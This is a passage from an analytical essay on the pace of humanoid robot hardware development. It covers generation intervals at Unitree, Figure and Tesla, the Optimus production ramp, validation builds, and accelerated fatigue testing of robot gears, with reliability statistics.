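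Boston Dynamics gives a commercial explanation for the timing. In its announcement, the company said it had been one of the few seriously investing in humanoids ten years earlier, and that customers who had succeeded with Spot and its warehouse robot, Stretch, now wanted to tackle harder tasks. Hyundai, which had invested in the company, was also planning new car factories where it could test Atlas. Until then Atlas had been a research robot. Its engineers could teach it parkour with better software and improve its parts one at a time, so they had less reason to replace the whole body.

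The next interval was 21 months, less than a quarter as long. By then Boston Dynamics had already switched to electric actuators and was developing a product for a particular customer. These intervals don't establish that a humanoid generation takes eight years or that engineers had become more than four times faster.

### Unitree's shorter intervals

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, built an electric quadruped called XDog while at university and started the company in 2016. According to Dao Insights' *Unitree Robotics*, he believed robots would sell only if their parts became affordable. Unitree used brushless electric motors with low gear ratios, a design called quasi-direct drive. These motors were weaker than hydraulics for the most demanding movements, but lighter, cheaper and easier to service.

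Unitree's first commercial robot, Laikago, cost about $20,000 to $30,000 in 2017. Four years later, the Go1, a smaller machine, cost about $2,700. By then, Unitree was developing consumer and industrial quadrupeds in parallel, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. When it introduced its first humanoid in 2023, it had about seven years of experience with motors, reducers and controllers for legged robots. The interval between the H1 and H2 doesn't include those years.

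Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* attributes Unitree's fast development and low prices to making its own motors, reducers and other core components. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* says the company designs and builds most of its parts, apart from commodities such as battery cells and computing boards. This should shorten some waits, because Unitree can decide which prototype parts to make first instead of joining a supplier's queue. But designing parts in-house isn't enough to produce frequent generations, since Tesla also designs its own motors and gearboxes and doesn't release new generations frequently.

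Unitree's finances help explain the growing number of its humanoids. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that humanoids rose from about 2 per cent of Unitree's revenue in 2023 to 52 per cent in 2025, when it shipped more than 5,500 of them. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) says the company went from a loss of 18 million yuan to a profit of 590 million over the same period, then spent more on research, including robot hardware, in early 2026. It launched three humanoids between August and October.

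Unitree's Superman can run at 12.66 metres a second and jump 2 metres from a standing start, according to company figures in TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) reports that the H2-X can operate for up to eight hours, compared with three for the H2. Unitree was selling shares to the public that summer, which may have encouraged it to show new robots. It had launched its first humanoid in a year when it lost money, and became profitable afterwards.

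### How sturdy, cheap legs made learned walking possible

Roboticists used to program walking by writing equations for a simplified model of the robot. Now they often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries many movements in simulation and receives a higher score for those that work. This training produces a policy, a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into commands for its joints. Engineers then load the policy onto a real robot, where it sometimes makes mistakes.

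Sangbae Kim, an MIT engineer who developed actuators for the Cheetah series of running robots, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots long before it became common. He said that robots with conventional motors broke whenever they failed to carry out a policy perfectly or hit an obstacle. When a foot hits the ground unexpectedly, the teeth of a high-ratio gearbox take much of the shock, whereas in a quasi-direct drive the impact can turn the motor instead.

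Motor current can also replace a torque sensor, as in AthenaZero. A walking robot's controller can then use the current to regulate the force of each step, without a sensor that adds cost and can break.

These actuators became cheaper and more widely available over the following decade. A laboratory could take more risks with a robot that cost a few thousand dollars than with a single expensive hydraulic one. According to ChinaTalk, universities are Unitree's most reliable customers. Kim says that reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, "but the hardware was the enabler".

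A sceptic can point out that the learning method was not enough until someone had built a suitable actuator, but an optimist can reply that researchers then improved walking mainly through software, without waiting for a new body each time. Figure reports that it trained a new policy in simulation and loaded it onto its existing Figure 03 robots, which could then use their cameras to climb stairs. But in March 2026 Jonathan Hurst of Agility and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that their companies' humanoids could not yet reliably handle every staircase and door.

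Hand hardware may now limit robots as leg hardware did before Kim's actuators. Most of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed expected further progress to require advances in both software and hardware, including touch sensors and hands that are strong but light and yielding. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake disagreed, saying that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely. None of them thought robots would need an entirely new materials technology such as artificial muscles. If the majority is right, a few improvements to the hand could make years of software progress possible, however often companies replace the rest of the robot.

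### Whether the intervals are a minimum

Several companies have introduced new generations faster than the recent median of 18 months, and in 1997 Honda introduced the P3 only nine months after the P2. The median therefore doesn't limit a company to four new generations in six years. The interval between generations can be much longer than the engineering requires, as with the eight years between the second and third versions of Atlas, or shorter than the engineering takes if work on two generations overlaps. The time from concept to working robot is better evidence of how fast development can go, and the London start-up Humanoid took seven months.

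The intervals between debuts are even weaker evidence of how long a prototype cycle takes, because they are consistent with both slow and fast cycles. Figure 02 and Figure 03 appeared 14 months (about 61 weeks) apart, which is long enough for nearly four consecutive 16-week cycles or thirteen 4.5-week cycles. Figure has not said how many it needed.

Increased investment has made new humanoids appear more often by paying for new companies and letting Unitree work on several robots at once, but it has not reliably shortened the interval between robots from the same company. Figure had recently raised $675 million when it introduced Figure 02, 10 months after its first robot. It announced another round of over $1 billion in Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* shortly before introducing Figure 03, which came 14 months after Figure 02. By November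 2026 it had more than $2 billion in cash. At 1X the interval rose from six months to eight, and at Tesla from 15 to at least 33.

One reason may be that later generations are harder to finish. An early prototype only has to work well enough to teach its designers something, but Figure 03 also needed moulds, dies and hundreds of suppliers who could deliver in quantity. Figure may also have used its money to change more in one generation rather than to finish it sooner. Testing that would require knowing how long the same changes would have taken with less money.

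It is even harder to attribute any shortening to AI. Martin writes that Figure accelerated its development with NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which simulates robots and produces artificial training data. NVIDIA sells the computing hardware that such simulations run on, and Martin does not say how long Figure 02 would have taken without them. Most of the uses Martin describes involve training the robot's control software, which affects when a new robot becomes useful more than when its body is ready.

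AI has probably also affected the timing by giving companies a reason to build new bodies. Figure designed the cameras and hands of Figure 03 around Helix, its AI model for controlling the robot, because the model needed better images and a sense of touch. Better AI also made investors more willing to fund humanoids. Both effects could make new generations appear sooner even if each prototype cycle took as long as before.

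## From working prototype to a product that can be manufactured

A robot can work well enough to appear in public and still be years away from production. Almost two years after Tesla showed the second Optimus, Elon Musk told investors it was "almost impossible to manufacture" (AlphaStreet, *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). An engineer building one robot can file down a part that doesn't fit, but a factory building thousands needs parts that fit every time, suppliers who can keep making them, and assembly steps that workers or machines can repeat all day.

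Hardware companies usually turn a working prototype into a product that can be manufactured through three builds: the engineering validation test (EVT), the design validation test (DVT) and the production validation test (PVT). Each build is a batch of complete products, usually larger than the last and made by methods closer to mass production.

### The three builds

Shedletsky, in *Hardware engineers speak in code*, describes the builds as consumer-electronics companies run them.

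| Build | Question | Typical units | Tooling | Settled by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVT | Does the design work, and what is wrong with it? | 100 to 1,000 | Often temporary | One design that meets every requirement |
| DVT | Can production tooling make this design with few rejects? | 300 to 2,000 | Production | The details of the design, and the first production tool for each part |
| PVT | Can the factory make it at full speed? | 1,000 to 20,000 | Production | The manufacturing process, on at least one line |

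Smaller companies build far fewer units. Bolt's *The Illustrated Guide to Product Development* gives 20 to 50 for a first EVT build, and Embedded Artistry's *Engineering Validation and Test [EVT]* gives an average of 5 to 12. Robot makers' builds are probably closer to these sizes, since a humanoid costs much more than a phone.

Small builds often miss rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction f of units, the chance that at least one of n units has it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that affects one robot in 100 has an 11 per cent chance of appearing in a build of 12, 39 per cent in a build of 50 and 95 per cent in a build of 300. Common faults show up in much smaller builds. Shedletsky writes that up to about 40 per cent of the units in an EVT build may fail.

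The builds vary in length, but each takes at least as long as the wait for its slowest part plus its longest test. ZetarMold quotes five to seven weeks for a fairly complex steel mould, so a DVT build with a week of assembly and four weeks of testing might take 10 to 12 weeks. Three such builds in a row would take seven or eight months, although the first can use faster temporary tooling and the last can reuse existing moulds.

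Tesla's plan for its electric truck, the Semi, was similar. In October 2025, the company had validation trucks on the road and planned larger builds by the end of the year, the first trucks from the new production line in early 2026, and substantial output in the second half of 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, still listed the factory's status as "commissioning".

### Why late changes cost more

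While a robot is a prototype, changing a machined metal part can take as little as three days. Once the part comes from a production mould, the same change may require a new mould and another five to seven weeks. Toolmakers can sometimes alter the old mould instead, but cutting steel away is much easier than adding it. The new part may also need different fixtures and another round of tests, and the company may have to scrap its stock of the old part.

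The hardware development consultancy null2one (2026) puts the relative cost of reversing a decision at 0.5 during the first proof of concept and over 100 once customers have the product. These figures are a rule of thumb, and the real ratio must vary a great deal, since a robot maker can replace a faulty cover in the field far more cheaply than a faulty hip joint.

### Which stages can overlap

Some of the work can run in parallel. A company can build its factory while still testing the robot, and its manufacturing engineers can review parts as the designers draw them. Production can also follow PVT without a break, because the company intends to sell the PVT units.

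A company can order production tooling before it has finished testing the design. Suppose a mould takes six weeks to arrive and the team orders it six weeks before engineering validation testing (EVT) ends. If the part passes its tests, the team saves six weeks. If the part fails, the team has to discard the mould and order another, but in this simple case it loses only money, because the new mould arrives no later than if the team had waited for the results before ordering.

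But overlapping can also waste engineers' time. Shedletsky warns against starting a DVT-sized build with an EVT-quality design and hoping to fix everything on the way. In Shedletsky's own experience and in interviews with many engineers, this has not gotten a product out sooner. A large build of an unfinished design produces hundreds of faulty units, and engineers have to work out which faults matter while the factory waits. AI that could diagnose faults quickly would make this approach more attractive.

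### What Tesla expected from Optimus

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Tesla was building only a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | A production prototype ready to show in February or March 2026 | Tesla had still not held an official debut in early October 2026 |
| October 2025 | Production to start towards the end of 2026 | Tesla announced the start on 21 October 2026 |
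| April 2026 | Production to start in late July or August | Tesla built several hundred a week in August but did not announce the start until October |
| April 2026 | Robots useful outside Tesla in 2027 | Tesla now expects the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |

The first forecast comes from *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). Longport gives a lower plan of 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. At 50 robots a week, Tesla would have needed about two years to build even the 5,000 planned for 2025.

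Longport says Musk reportedly dropped the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the hand's design. Musk told investors that October that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot's electromechanical parts combined. Most of the actuators that move the fingers are in the forearm, so a change to the hand can affect the forearm too. A year later the hand was still changing, and Tesla's engineers had doubts about the reliability of the robot's custom gears.

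The missed targets are a better measure of Musk's optimism than of the time Tesla lost, because nobody has shown that 10,000 robots in 2025 was feasible. Tesla met the October 2025 forecast for the start of production, at least by its own definition. It also had non-engineering reasons to postpone the debut. Musk said in April 2026 that the new robot worked but needed some cosmetic changes, and that competitors copied whatever Tesla showed.

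### Ten thousand parts and no supply chain

Musk's main explanation for the slow start is that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and Tesla can build robots only as fast as the slowest of them allows. If each robot needs one set of each part, and suppliers can deliver r₁ sets of the first part a week, r₂ of the second and so on, weekly output is at most

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

Suppose a factory can get 20,000 sets of most robot parts a week, but only 500 sets of gears and 300 pairs of hands, so it can build only 300 robots a week. If it doubles its supply of hands, output rises only to 500, because there are only enough gears for 500 robots. This makes output hard to predict, since managers may not know which part will limit production next.

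Having more parts makes a long delay more likely, but the delay doesn't grow in proportion. Suppose the company works on all the parts at once, and each part has an independent, exponentially distributed delay averaging one week. The longest delay among n parts then averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n weeks.

That is 5.2 weeks for 100 parts and 9.8 weeks for 10,000. AI could help by working on thousands of parts at once, which few human teams could do. But real parts vary in difficulty, and fixing the other 9,999 sooner would not help if the hand still took a year.

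Musk also said that Tesla cannot buy most of these parts from existing suppliers. On the July 2026 call (transcribed by AllMind AI, 2026), he said that the difficulty of increasing production is proportional to how new the parts are. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them. For Optimus, it has had to make parts itself or find suppliers willing to develop them. Another Tesla executive said suppliers were investing in small injection-moulded metal parts and flexible circuits.

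Robot makers can already buy many standard parts and even some complete joints, so the claim that "there is no supply chain" is overstated. Musk also has an interest in making that claim, because it supports his argument on the October 2025 call that start-ups would struggle to make humanoids without Tesla's manufacturing skills. A narrower claim about custom parts is sound, because a supplier that makes good motors may still need months to make a new one to Tesla's design. Tesla's choice of custom parts is therefore one cause of the delay.

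### Converting the Fremont factory

Tesla put its first large Optimus line in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that had made the Model S and Model X. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives the line's intended capacity as a million robots a year. Alvarez (2026), in *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, records Musk's account of the conversion. Workers dismantled the small-parts equipment first, because the factory finished making those parts earliest, and left final assembly until the last cars were complete in early May. They then had to install, wire, network and test the new machines. Musk said doing all this in four months would be extremely fast.

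Tesla announced the start of production about five and a half months after it built the last cars. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company had installed the "vast majority" of the line by then. Kokotajlo had guessed that a superintelligence could refit existing factories within six months to make a million robots a year. Tesla installed most of a line of that size in about the same time without a superintelligence, although it had begun planning the line in 2025.

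But a million robots a year is about 20,000 a week, and Tesla's reported output in August was only a few per cent of that. Musk expected reaching full speed to take at least another year, because parts of the design were still changing. Converting a factory can be quick, as Todd and Kokotajlo suppose, but it doesn't help much until the company has a design the factory can make.

### What Tesla was building in 2026

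*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the early robots, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Tesla increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and its managers wanted an automated line that could make over 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Workers were manually fitting more than 100 small parts into the robots' hands and forearms. Some parts did not line up on the assembly line, the hands were fragile, and suppliers struggled to maintain quality as orders grew.

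Tesla used most of these robots itself, for testing and for collecting training data. Those working in its factories did specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla was building V3 but planned to sell a different version, which will have to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability.

In October, Tesla announced it had made its first humanoids of production quality. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that the company considered its process good enough for a commercial product but said both the design and the process needed more work. This is compatible with the earlier report if "production quality" describes how well Tesla builds the robots rather than how long they last. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Tesla published neither its output nor, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes, a production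 target.

Optimus therefore doesn't clearly match any one of the three builds. At 300 robots a week, Tesla would make enough for a small PVT build in less than a month. But it was still changing the hand, which a company would normally settle by the end of DVT. This resembles the overlap that Shedletsky warns against, except that Tesla can use robots it cannot sell. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks to produce training data.

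### Which delays AI could have shortened

The hand caused the best-documented design delay. Tesla's designers and manufacturing engineers review the robot together because they often find that a part is too hard to make and has to change. An AI that understood the limits of each manufacturing process could catch many of these problems before anyone ordered the part. It would have more trouble predicting how long a soft fingertip or a tiny gear will last. Tangermann reports that Tesla is developing a replaceable glove that contains the touch sensors, which may avoid some of that problem because worn sensors would not require a new hand.

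AI could inspect suppliers' parts and trace defects to a particular machine or batch of material. A good diagnosis might save several rounds of trial and error, but the supplier would still have to correct the mould or machine and make another batch. A supplier that needs more machines also has to wait for them.

Assembly is harder to speed up while people have to fit the smallest parts. AI could design a hand with fewer parts, or help engineers correct the alignment of the automated equipment. Robots with good enough hands could also fit the parts, but Tesla is still trying to build such hands. Early robots may therefore be of little help in building their successors' hands, which take the most work.

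Software was a separate obstacle, and the one better AI would most directly remove. The robots could not yet handle general tasks, and learning a basic task could take days, so Optimus would not have been ready for customers in the summer of 2026 even with flawless hands. A model that learned from less practice might also save Tesla from building thousands of robots just to train it.

These delays also overlapped. Musk expects Tesla to solve the remaining problems with the AI, the mechanical design and reliability by around the end of 2027. If each takes until then, finishing just the software or the hand sooner would not bring deliveries forward, so AI would have to speed up work on all three. The Optimus case therefore supports the weak claim that hardware takes time, but we can't tell from it how long the hardware would have taken if the software had been ready.

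### Changing the robot after production starts

In October 2025, an analyst asked when Tesla would be able to freeze the hardware design of its robots. Musk answered that Tesla would not freeze it even at the start of production and would keep making "rolling changes", because engineers discover some manufacturing problems only very late.

On this view, the three builds are less of a barrier than they appear. A company can start with an imperfect robot, use it in its own factories, and improve one part at a time without waiting for a new hardware generation. It learns from hundreds of robots a week instead of a few dozen prototypes. This is easier for Tesla because it is its own first customer and can repair or scrap its robots without a recall.

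The cost of a design change depends on how many robots the factory makes before the change takes effect. If a new part takes eight weeks to reach the line, a factory making 400 robots a week will build 3,200 with the old part, and one making 20,000 a week will build 160,000. Tesla can afford many changes early in the production ramp, but each one becomes more expensive as output grows, unless the part is easy to replace in finished robots. Changing the robot's hand may also mean retraining the software that controls it.

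Rolling changes have not removed the delay at Tesla. Musk said full output is still at least a year away because the design is unfinished. Tesla has been able to start production without settling the design, but it still has to settle enough of it to justify automating the work and ordering 20,000 sets of parts a week. It also has to make the robot durable enough to sell, and Musk gave a robot that wears out after a month as an example of what Tesla must avoid.

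## How far durability testing can be hurried

A robot maker can pay to get a gear in one week instead of six, but it can't buy a new design that has already run for 20,000 hours. A robot that works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, takes ten years to run that long. Running day and night on a test stand, it would take 2.3 years, still about seven times as long as the 16-week prototype cycle in the earlier example.

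Making parts more durable also makes them slower to test, because they take longer to fail. *Research Progress on Mechanical Properties and Fatigue Failure of Harmonic Drive Flexspline* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that surface treatments such as shot peening, which hammers metal with small beads, can lengthen a gear part's fatigue life by up to 66 per cent. Testing the treated part to failure may then take up to 66 per cent longer. According to *Accelerated Fatigue Test for Electric Vehicle Reducer Based on the SVR–FDS Method*, fatigue testing already accounts for more than half the time spent on a new reducer for an electric car.

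Most prototypes don't need a full life test. A few days of running can expose the worst faults, and the team can fix those first. But a company that promises customers its robots will work for years needs evidence that the joints will last. Engineers can get this evidence sooner by running parts harder than normal, testing more copies for less time, or measuring wear before anything breaks.

### How joints fail

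Gear teeth usually break from fatigue, as repeated loads start a small crack at the root that grows until the tooth breaks. *MOBIUS* (2025) describes a robot that walks, crawls, climbs and rolls, and estimates that its gears would last about 280,000 cycles at the peak torque of walking. If every step loaded the same tooth that heavily, a leg taking one step a second would reach this limit after 78 hours.

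The weak point in a strain wave gear is often the flexspline, a thin toothed cup. An oval plug called the wave generator, with a thin ball bearing around it, turns inside the cup and bends it twice per turn. At 2,000 turns a minute, the cup bends 240,000 times an hour. Lian and colleagues attribute the cup's fatigue to stress concentrated at the roots of the teeth and repeated bending of the wall.

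Bearings also wear. *An Investigation of the Contact Fatigue Characteristics of an RV Reducer Crankshaft* describes a test in which a heavy-duty cycloidal reducer ran for about 2,150 hours, or 90 days, before its efficiency fell below 85 per cent. When the researchers took it apart, they found severe wear where a bearing ran against the crankshaft. Grease breaks down too, but Harmonic Drive's *Component Sets SHG/SHF*, a catalogue of strain wave gears, excludes lubricant life from its life graph.

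Overheating can stop a joint long before it wears out. DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robot mass production hits a thermal wall* reports that the gaps inside humanoid joints are typically under 2 millimetres, which leaves little room for cooling, and that heat protection can reduce a joint's maximum torque by 40 per cent or more. The gearbox maker Khgears said that strain wave gears are less than 80 per cent efficient and its own new gearbox nearly 95 per cent. By these figures, a strain wave gear turns about four times as much of the motor's power into heat. Khgears was promoting a rival product, but Harmonic Drive (2014) also gives an efficiency of 78 per cent in one worked example.

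Cables crack or come loose as they flex, as they did in Agility's and Figure's humanoids, and the tendons that pull some robots' fingers can fray. Impacts can also break parts. The small four-legged robot in *Design of Q8bot* (2025) survived repeated jumping tests with its motors and gearboxes intact, but some drops from 75 centimetres and one metre broke a gearbox. Repeated smaller impacts can wear parts down. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid that switches between feet and wheels by locking its ankles. After more than 80 switches under the robot's full weight, the locking parts had worn by up to half a millimetre, the aluminium ones more than the titanium ones.

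A harsher test doesn't speed up all of these failures equally.

| Failure | Depends mostly on | How to hurry a test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear-tooth or flexspline fatigue | Number and size of loads | More torque or speed | Teeth strip or the cup buckles |
| Bearing wear | Load and number of turns | More torque or speed | The grease film fails |
| Lubricant breakdown | Heat and running time | Higher temperature | The grease decomposes in a new way |
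| Cable or tendon fatigue | Number and tightness of bends | Faster bending | Friction overheats the cable |
| Impact damage | Number and force of blows | More frequent blows | A harder blow breaks a part that would normally wear |

Doubling a joint's torque may wear out its bearing in an eighth of the time, but a cable in the same joint still bends only once per movement. Engineers therefore need to test some parts separately or increase several kinds of stress at once.

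### The life formula for strain wave gears

Harmonic Drive calculates the life of a strain wave gear in hours as

L = L₀ × (Tᵣ / T)³ × (Nᵣ / N).

L₀ is the gear's life at its rated torque Tᵣ and rated input speed Nᵣ, and T and N are the average torque and input speed in use. Doubling the speed halves the gear's life, and doubling the torque divides it by eight. In the standard series at the rated load, 10 per cent of gears fail by 7,000 hours (the L10 life) and half fail by 35,000 hours (the L50 life).

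In the catalogue's worked example, a gear rated at 294 newton-metres carries 319 on average, but turns at 1,440 revolutions a minute instead of 2,000. Its L10 life is 7,000 × (294/319)³ × (2,000/1,440), or about 7,610 hours. The extra torque alone would shorten its life by 22 per cent, but the lower speed more than offsets this.

The cube in the formula comes from bearing fatigue theory. *An efficient hybrid reliability analysis method with application to the harmonic drive* also uses an exponent of 3 for ball bearings. Harmonic Drive says it rates the flexspline for unlimited fatigue life, so the formula predicts only when the wave generator's bearing will fail.

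The formula also gives an acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of a harsher test stands for:

A = (T in the test / T in use)³ × (N in the test / N in use).

Suppose a designer wants 90 per cent of a robot's gears to last 20,000 hours at the rated speed, and chooses a gear from the company's high-torque series with a rated torque of 87 newton-metres and an L10 life of 10,000 hours. The average torque in use must then not exceed 69 newton-metres. A test at twice that torque, 138 newton-metres, has an acceleration factor of 2³, or 8, so it takes 2,500 hours, or about 104 days. Raising the input speed from 2,000 to 3,500 revolutions a minute, the limit on average speed for a greased gear, would shorten the test to about 60 days, still nearly three times the three weeks allowed for testing in the earlier example.

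If the robot put only half as much torque on the same gear, the 138 newton-metre test would have an acceleration factor of 64 and take 13 days at the rated speed. A team can therefore shorten the test by choosing a larger gear than the robot needs, but the robot then has to carry the extra weight.

### When overload changes the failure

At three times the normal torque, the formula gives an acceleration factor of 27 and a test of only 31 days. But that torque is 207 newton-metres, which exceeds Harmonic Drive's limits for this gear of 140 on average and 204 for repeated peaks. The company permits higher torques only briefly, as in a collision or an emergency stop. Under such loads the flexspline may bend no more than 10,000 times in total, a limit it would reach in two and a half minutes at 2,000 revolutions a minute. At eight to nine times the rated torque, the teeth can skip out of place,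 and at 16 to 17 times the flexspline can buckle.

Testing a gear until it buckles shows how strong its cup is, but not how long its bearing would last in a robot. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of test. Engineers overload a product to make it fail quickly and find its weak points. When they want to estimate its life, they stay within its specified limits so that the results apply to normal use. The 104-day test only just meets this standard, because its torque of 138 newton-metres is barely below the limit for average torque.

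Kapa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BiPathCPG*, tested 3D-printed plastic planetary gearboxes and found negligible wear after 12 hours at about 8 newton-metres. At about 28 newton-metres, the teeth of the central gear stripped after 37 minutes in one run and 45 in another. Engineers can use the failures at the higher load to make the teeth stronger, but not to calculate how many hours of gradual wear the gearbox would survive at 8 newton-metres.

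Engineers have to find out how much they can overload a part before the way it fails changes. *Lifetime estimation of harmonic reducer for manufacturing robot using accelerated life test* (2022) first raised the torque in steps to find the highest usable level. Earlier tests cited in the next study used three to six times the rated torque without checking that the gears failed as they would at normal loads.

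*Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025) tested five strain wave gears rated at 50 newton-metres. Each ran at 2,000 revolutions a minute until its vibration passed a set limit.

| Gears | Torque | Life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 newton-metres throughout | 6.0, 7.6 and 8.0 hours |
| 1 | 100 for 2 hours, then 75 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 | 100 for 2 hours, 75 for 2 hours, then 50 | 166.9 hours |

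All five flexsplines cracked from fatigue. At twice the rated torque, the bearing formula gives the standard Harmonic Drive series an L10 life of 875 hours, over 100 times longer than these gears lasted. The gears came from another manufacturer, so the tests don't prove Harmonic Drive's figures wrong, but they show why engineers need to know which part will fail first before they choose a formula.

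The lives don't follow a cube law either. The estimates here are rough and assume that each hour at a given torque uses up a fixed share of a gear's life. The three gears at 100 newton-metres lasted 7.2 hours on average, so two hours at that torque used up about 28 per cent of the fourth gear's life. It lasted another 6.3 hours at 75, which implies a full life of about 8.8 hours at that torque. By the same method, the fifth gear had used up about half its life before it ran for 163 hours at 50, which implies a full life there of about 330 hours. Lowering the torque from 100 to 75 newton-metres would lengthen a gear's life by only about 20 per cent, but halving it would make the gear last about 46 times as long, compared with eight times under a cube law. With only one gear at each of the lower loads, chance could explain some of this pattern.

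The researchers argue that the gears failed in the same way at the rated torque and at double that torque, because the cracks formed in similar places and stiffness fell roughly linearly at both loads. This is useful evidence, but the gear that finished its test at the rated torque had already spent four hours overloaded, and its crack may have started then. Running a new gear at the rated torque from the beginning would settle the question, though it might take several weeks or much longer.

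### Testing more copies for less time

A company can also test more copies. Suppose each gear has a probability R of surviving one full life. The chance that all n gears survive is Rⁿ. If R were only 90 per cent, the chance that 22 out of 22 would survive is 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent. A team that sees no failures among 22 gears can therefore claim at least 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. For a confidence level C, the number of gears needed is

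n = ln(1 − C) / ln R,

rounded up. For 90 per cent reliability and confidence, this gives 21.9, or 22 gears. If one fails, the team needs a larger test to make the same claim.

To stop the test before a full life has passed, engineers need to know how the risk of failure changes with age. They often use the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that survive to time t is

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β).

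The scale η sets how long parts typically last, and the shape β sets how sharply the failures bunch together. If β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If β is greater than 1, the risk rises with age, as it does for wear. Over a fraction m of a full life, the exponent is m^β times as large, so the number of gears becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / (m^β × ln R).

With a shape parameter of 2, a half-length test needs 21.9/0.5², or 88 gears after rounding up. Halving the test time quadruples the number of gears, so the team needs twice as many machine-hours. The numbers below are for 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, with no failures.

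| Length of test | β = 1.17 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lives | 10 gears | 6 gears | 1 gear |
| One life | 22 gears | 22 gears | 22 gears |
| Half a life | 50 gears | 88 gears | 5,595 gears |

The first column uses the β implied by Harmonic Drive's bearing figures, which put L50 life at five times L10 life. The last column uses a rough estimate from the three overloaded gears that cracked after 6.0, 7.6 and 8.0 hours. Their lives are so close together that a test half as long would almost always have ended without a failure, even though every gear was about to crack. Three gears are too few to estimate β precisely, but they show how much a wrong assumption could matter. A team that tested 88 gears for half a life because it expected bearing wear would learn very little about the flexspline.

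The number of joints that must be tested also rises with the number in each robot. If a humanoid has 28 identical joints and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that all of them last is only 5 per cent. For 90 per cent of robots to need no joint replaced, each joint has to be about 99.6 per cent reliable. Showing that requires testing 612 joints for one full life each, or 153 for two lives each if the shape parameter is 2. This is a strict standard, since a company could plan to replace a few joints during a robot's life.

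Published tests of robot actuators are far smaller. In Chi and colleagues' 60-hour test, the Berkeley robot's printed actuator swung a half-kilogram weight on a half-metre pendulum 108,000 times. They measured the actuator's efficiency and backlash (the play between the gears) every hour for the first 12 hours, then every 12 hours. Efficiency dipped early but returned almost to its original level.

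The load was light. Holding the pendulum level takes about 2.5 newton-metres, an eighth of the 20 that Chi and colleagues applied when measuring the stiffness of the same type of actuator. At 90 per cent confidence, one survivor shows only that at least 10 per cent of such actuators would last 60 hours under that load. Chi and colleagues say they did not sufficiently study how heat affects the printed parts during long operation. The test is good evidence that the plastic gears don't wear out almost immediately, which was a reasonable worry, but not that they would last for years.

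### What AI could add

AI could help engineers stop tests before parts break. They already do this by measuring wear repeatedly and extending the trend until the part would be unusable. If a gear's backlash grows steadily by one unit every 1,000 hours and the limit is ten, 2,000 hours of testing are enough to predict a life of 10,000 hours. Accelerated tests can still be slow. In an example from *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025), researchers ran devices at three high temperatures for about six months.

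The accuracy of a life prediction depends on what is measured. In the 2025 test of five strain wave gears, stiffness fell steadily throughout each gear's life. But in the gear that finished at the rated torque, the growth in backlash slowed almost to a stop before the flexspline cracked. An AI that predicted that gear's life from backlash alone would have greatly overestimated it. A vibration signal also revealed the crack, but it was absent in the middle of a gear's life and grew in the last few minutes before the fracture. Detecting it could prevent damage to the rest of a robot but would hardly shorten a life test.

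AI could find patterns that engineers miss across many measurements, but it needs examples of failures to learn from. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) describes a statistical model trained on two bearings that ran until they failed and tested on a third. All three had the same kind of defect, so a good prediction for the third is weak evidence that the model would recognise a different one. Companies could improve such models by sharing test records, including those of failures they now keep private. AI might also derive models of component life from physics, though that depends on simulating contact and friction accurately.

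Robots in use could provide much more data. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day accumulates 20,000 hours every day. If none of them failed and the Weibull shape were 2, the company could claim 90 per cent reliability over 20,000 hours after about 148 days, whereas a single robot would take 1,000 days just to work 20,000 hours. With a shape of 4, the fleet would need about 384 days. After 148 days, even the oldest robot would have worked for less than 3,000 hours, so large fleets are very good at revealing rare faults that appear early, but less useful for faults that appear only in old machines.

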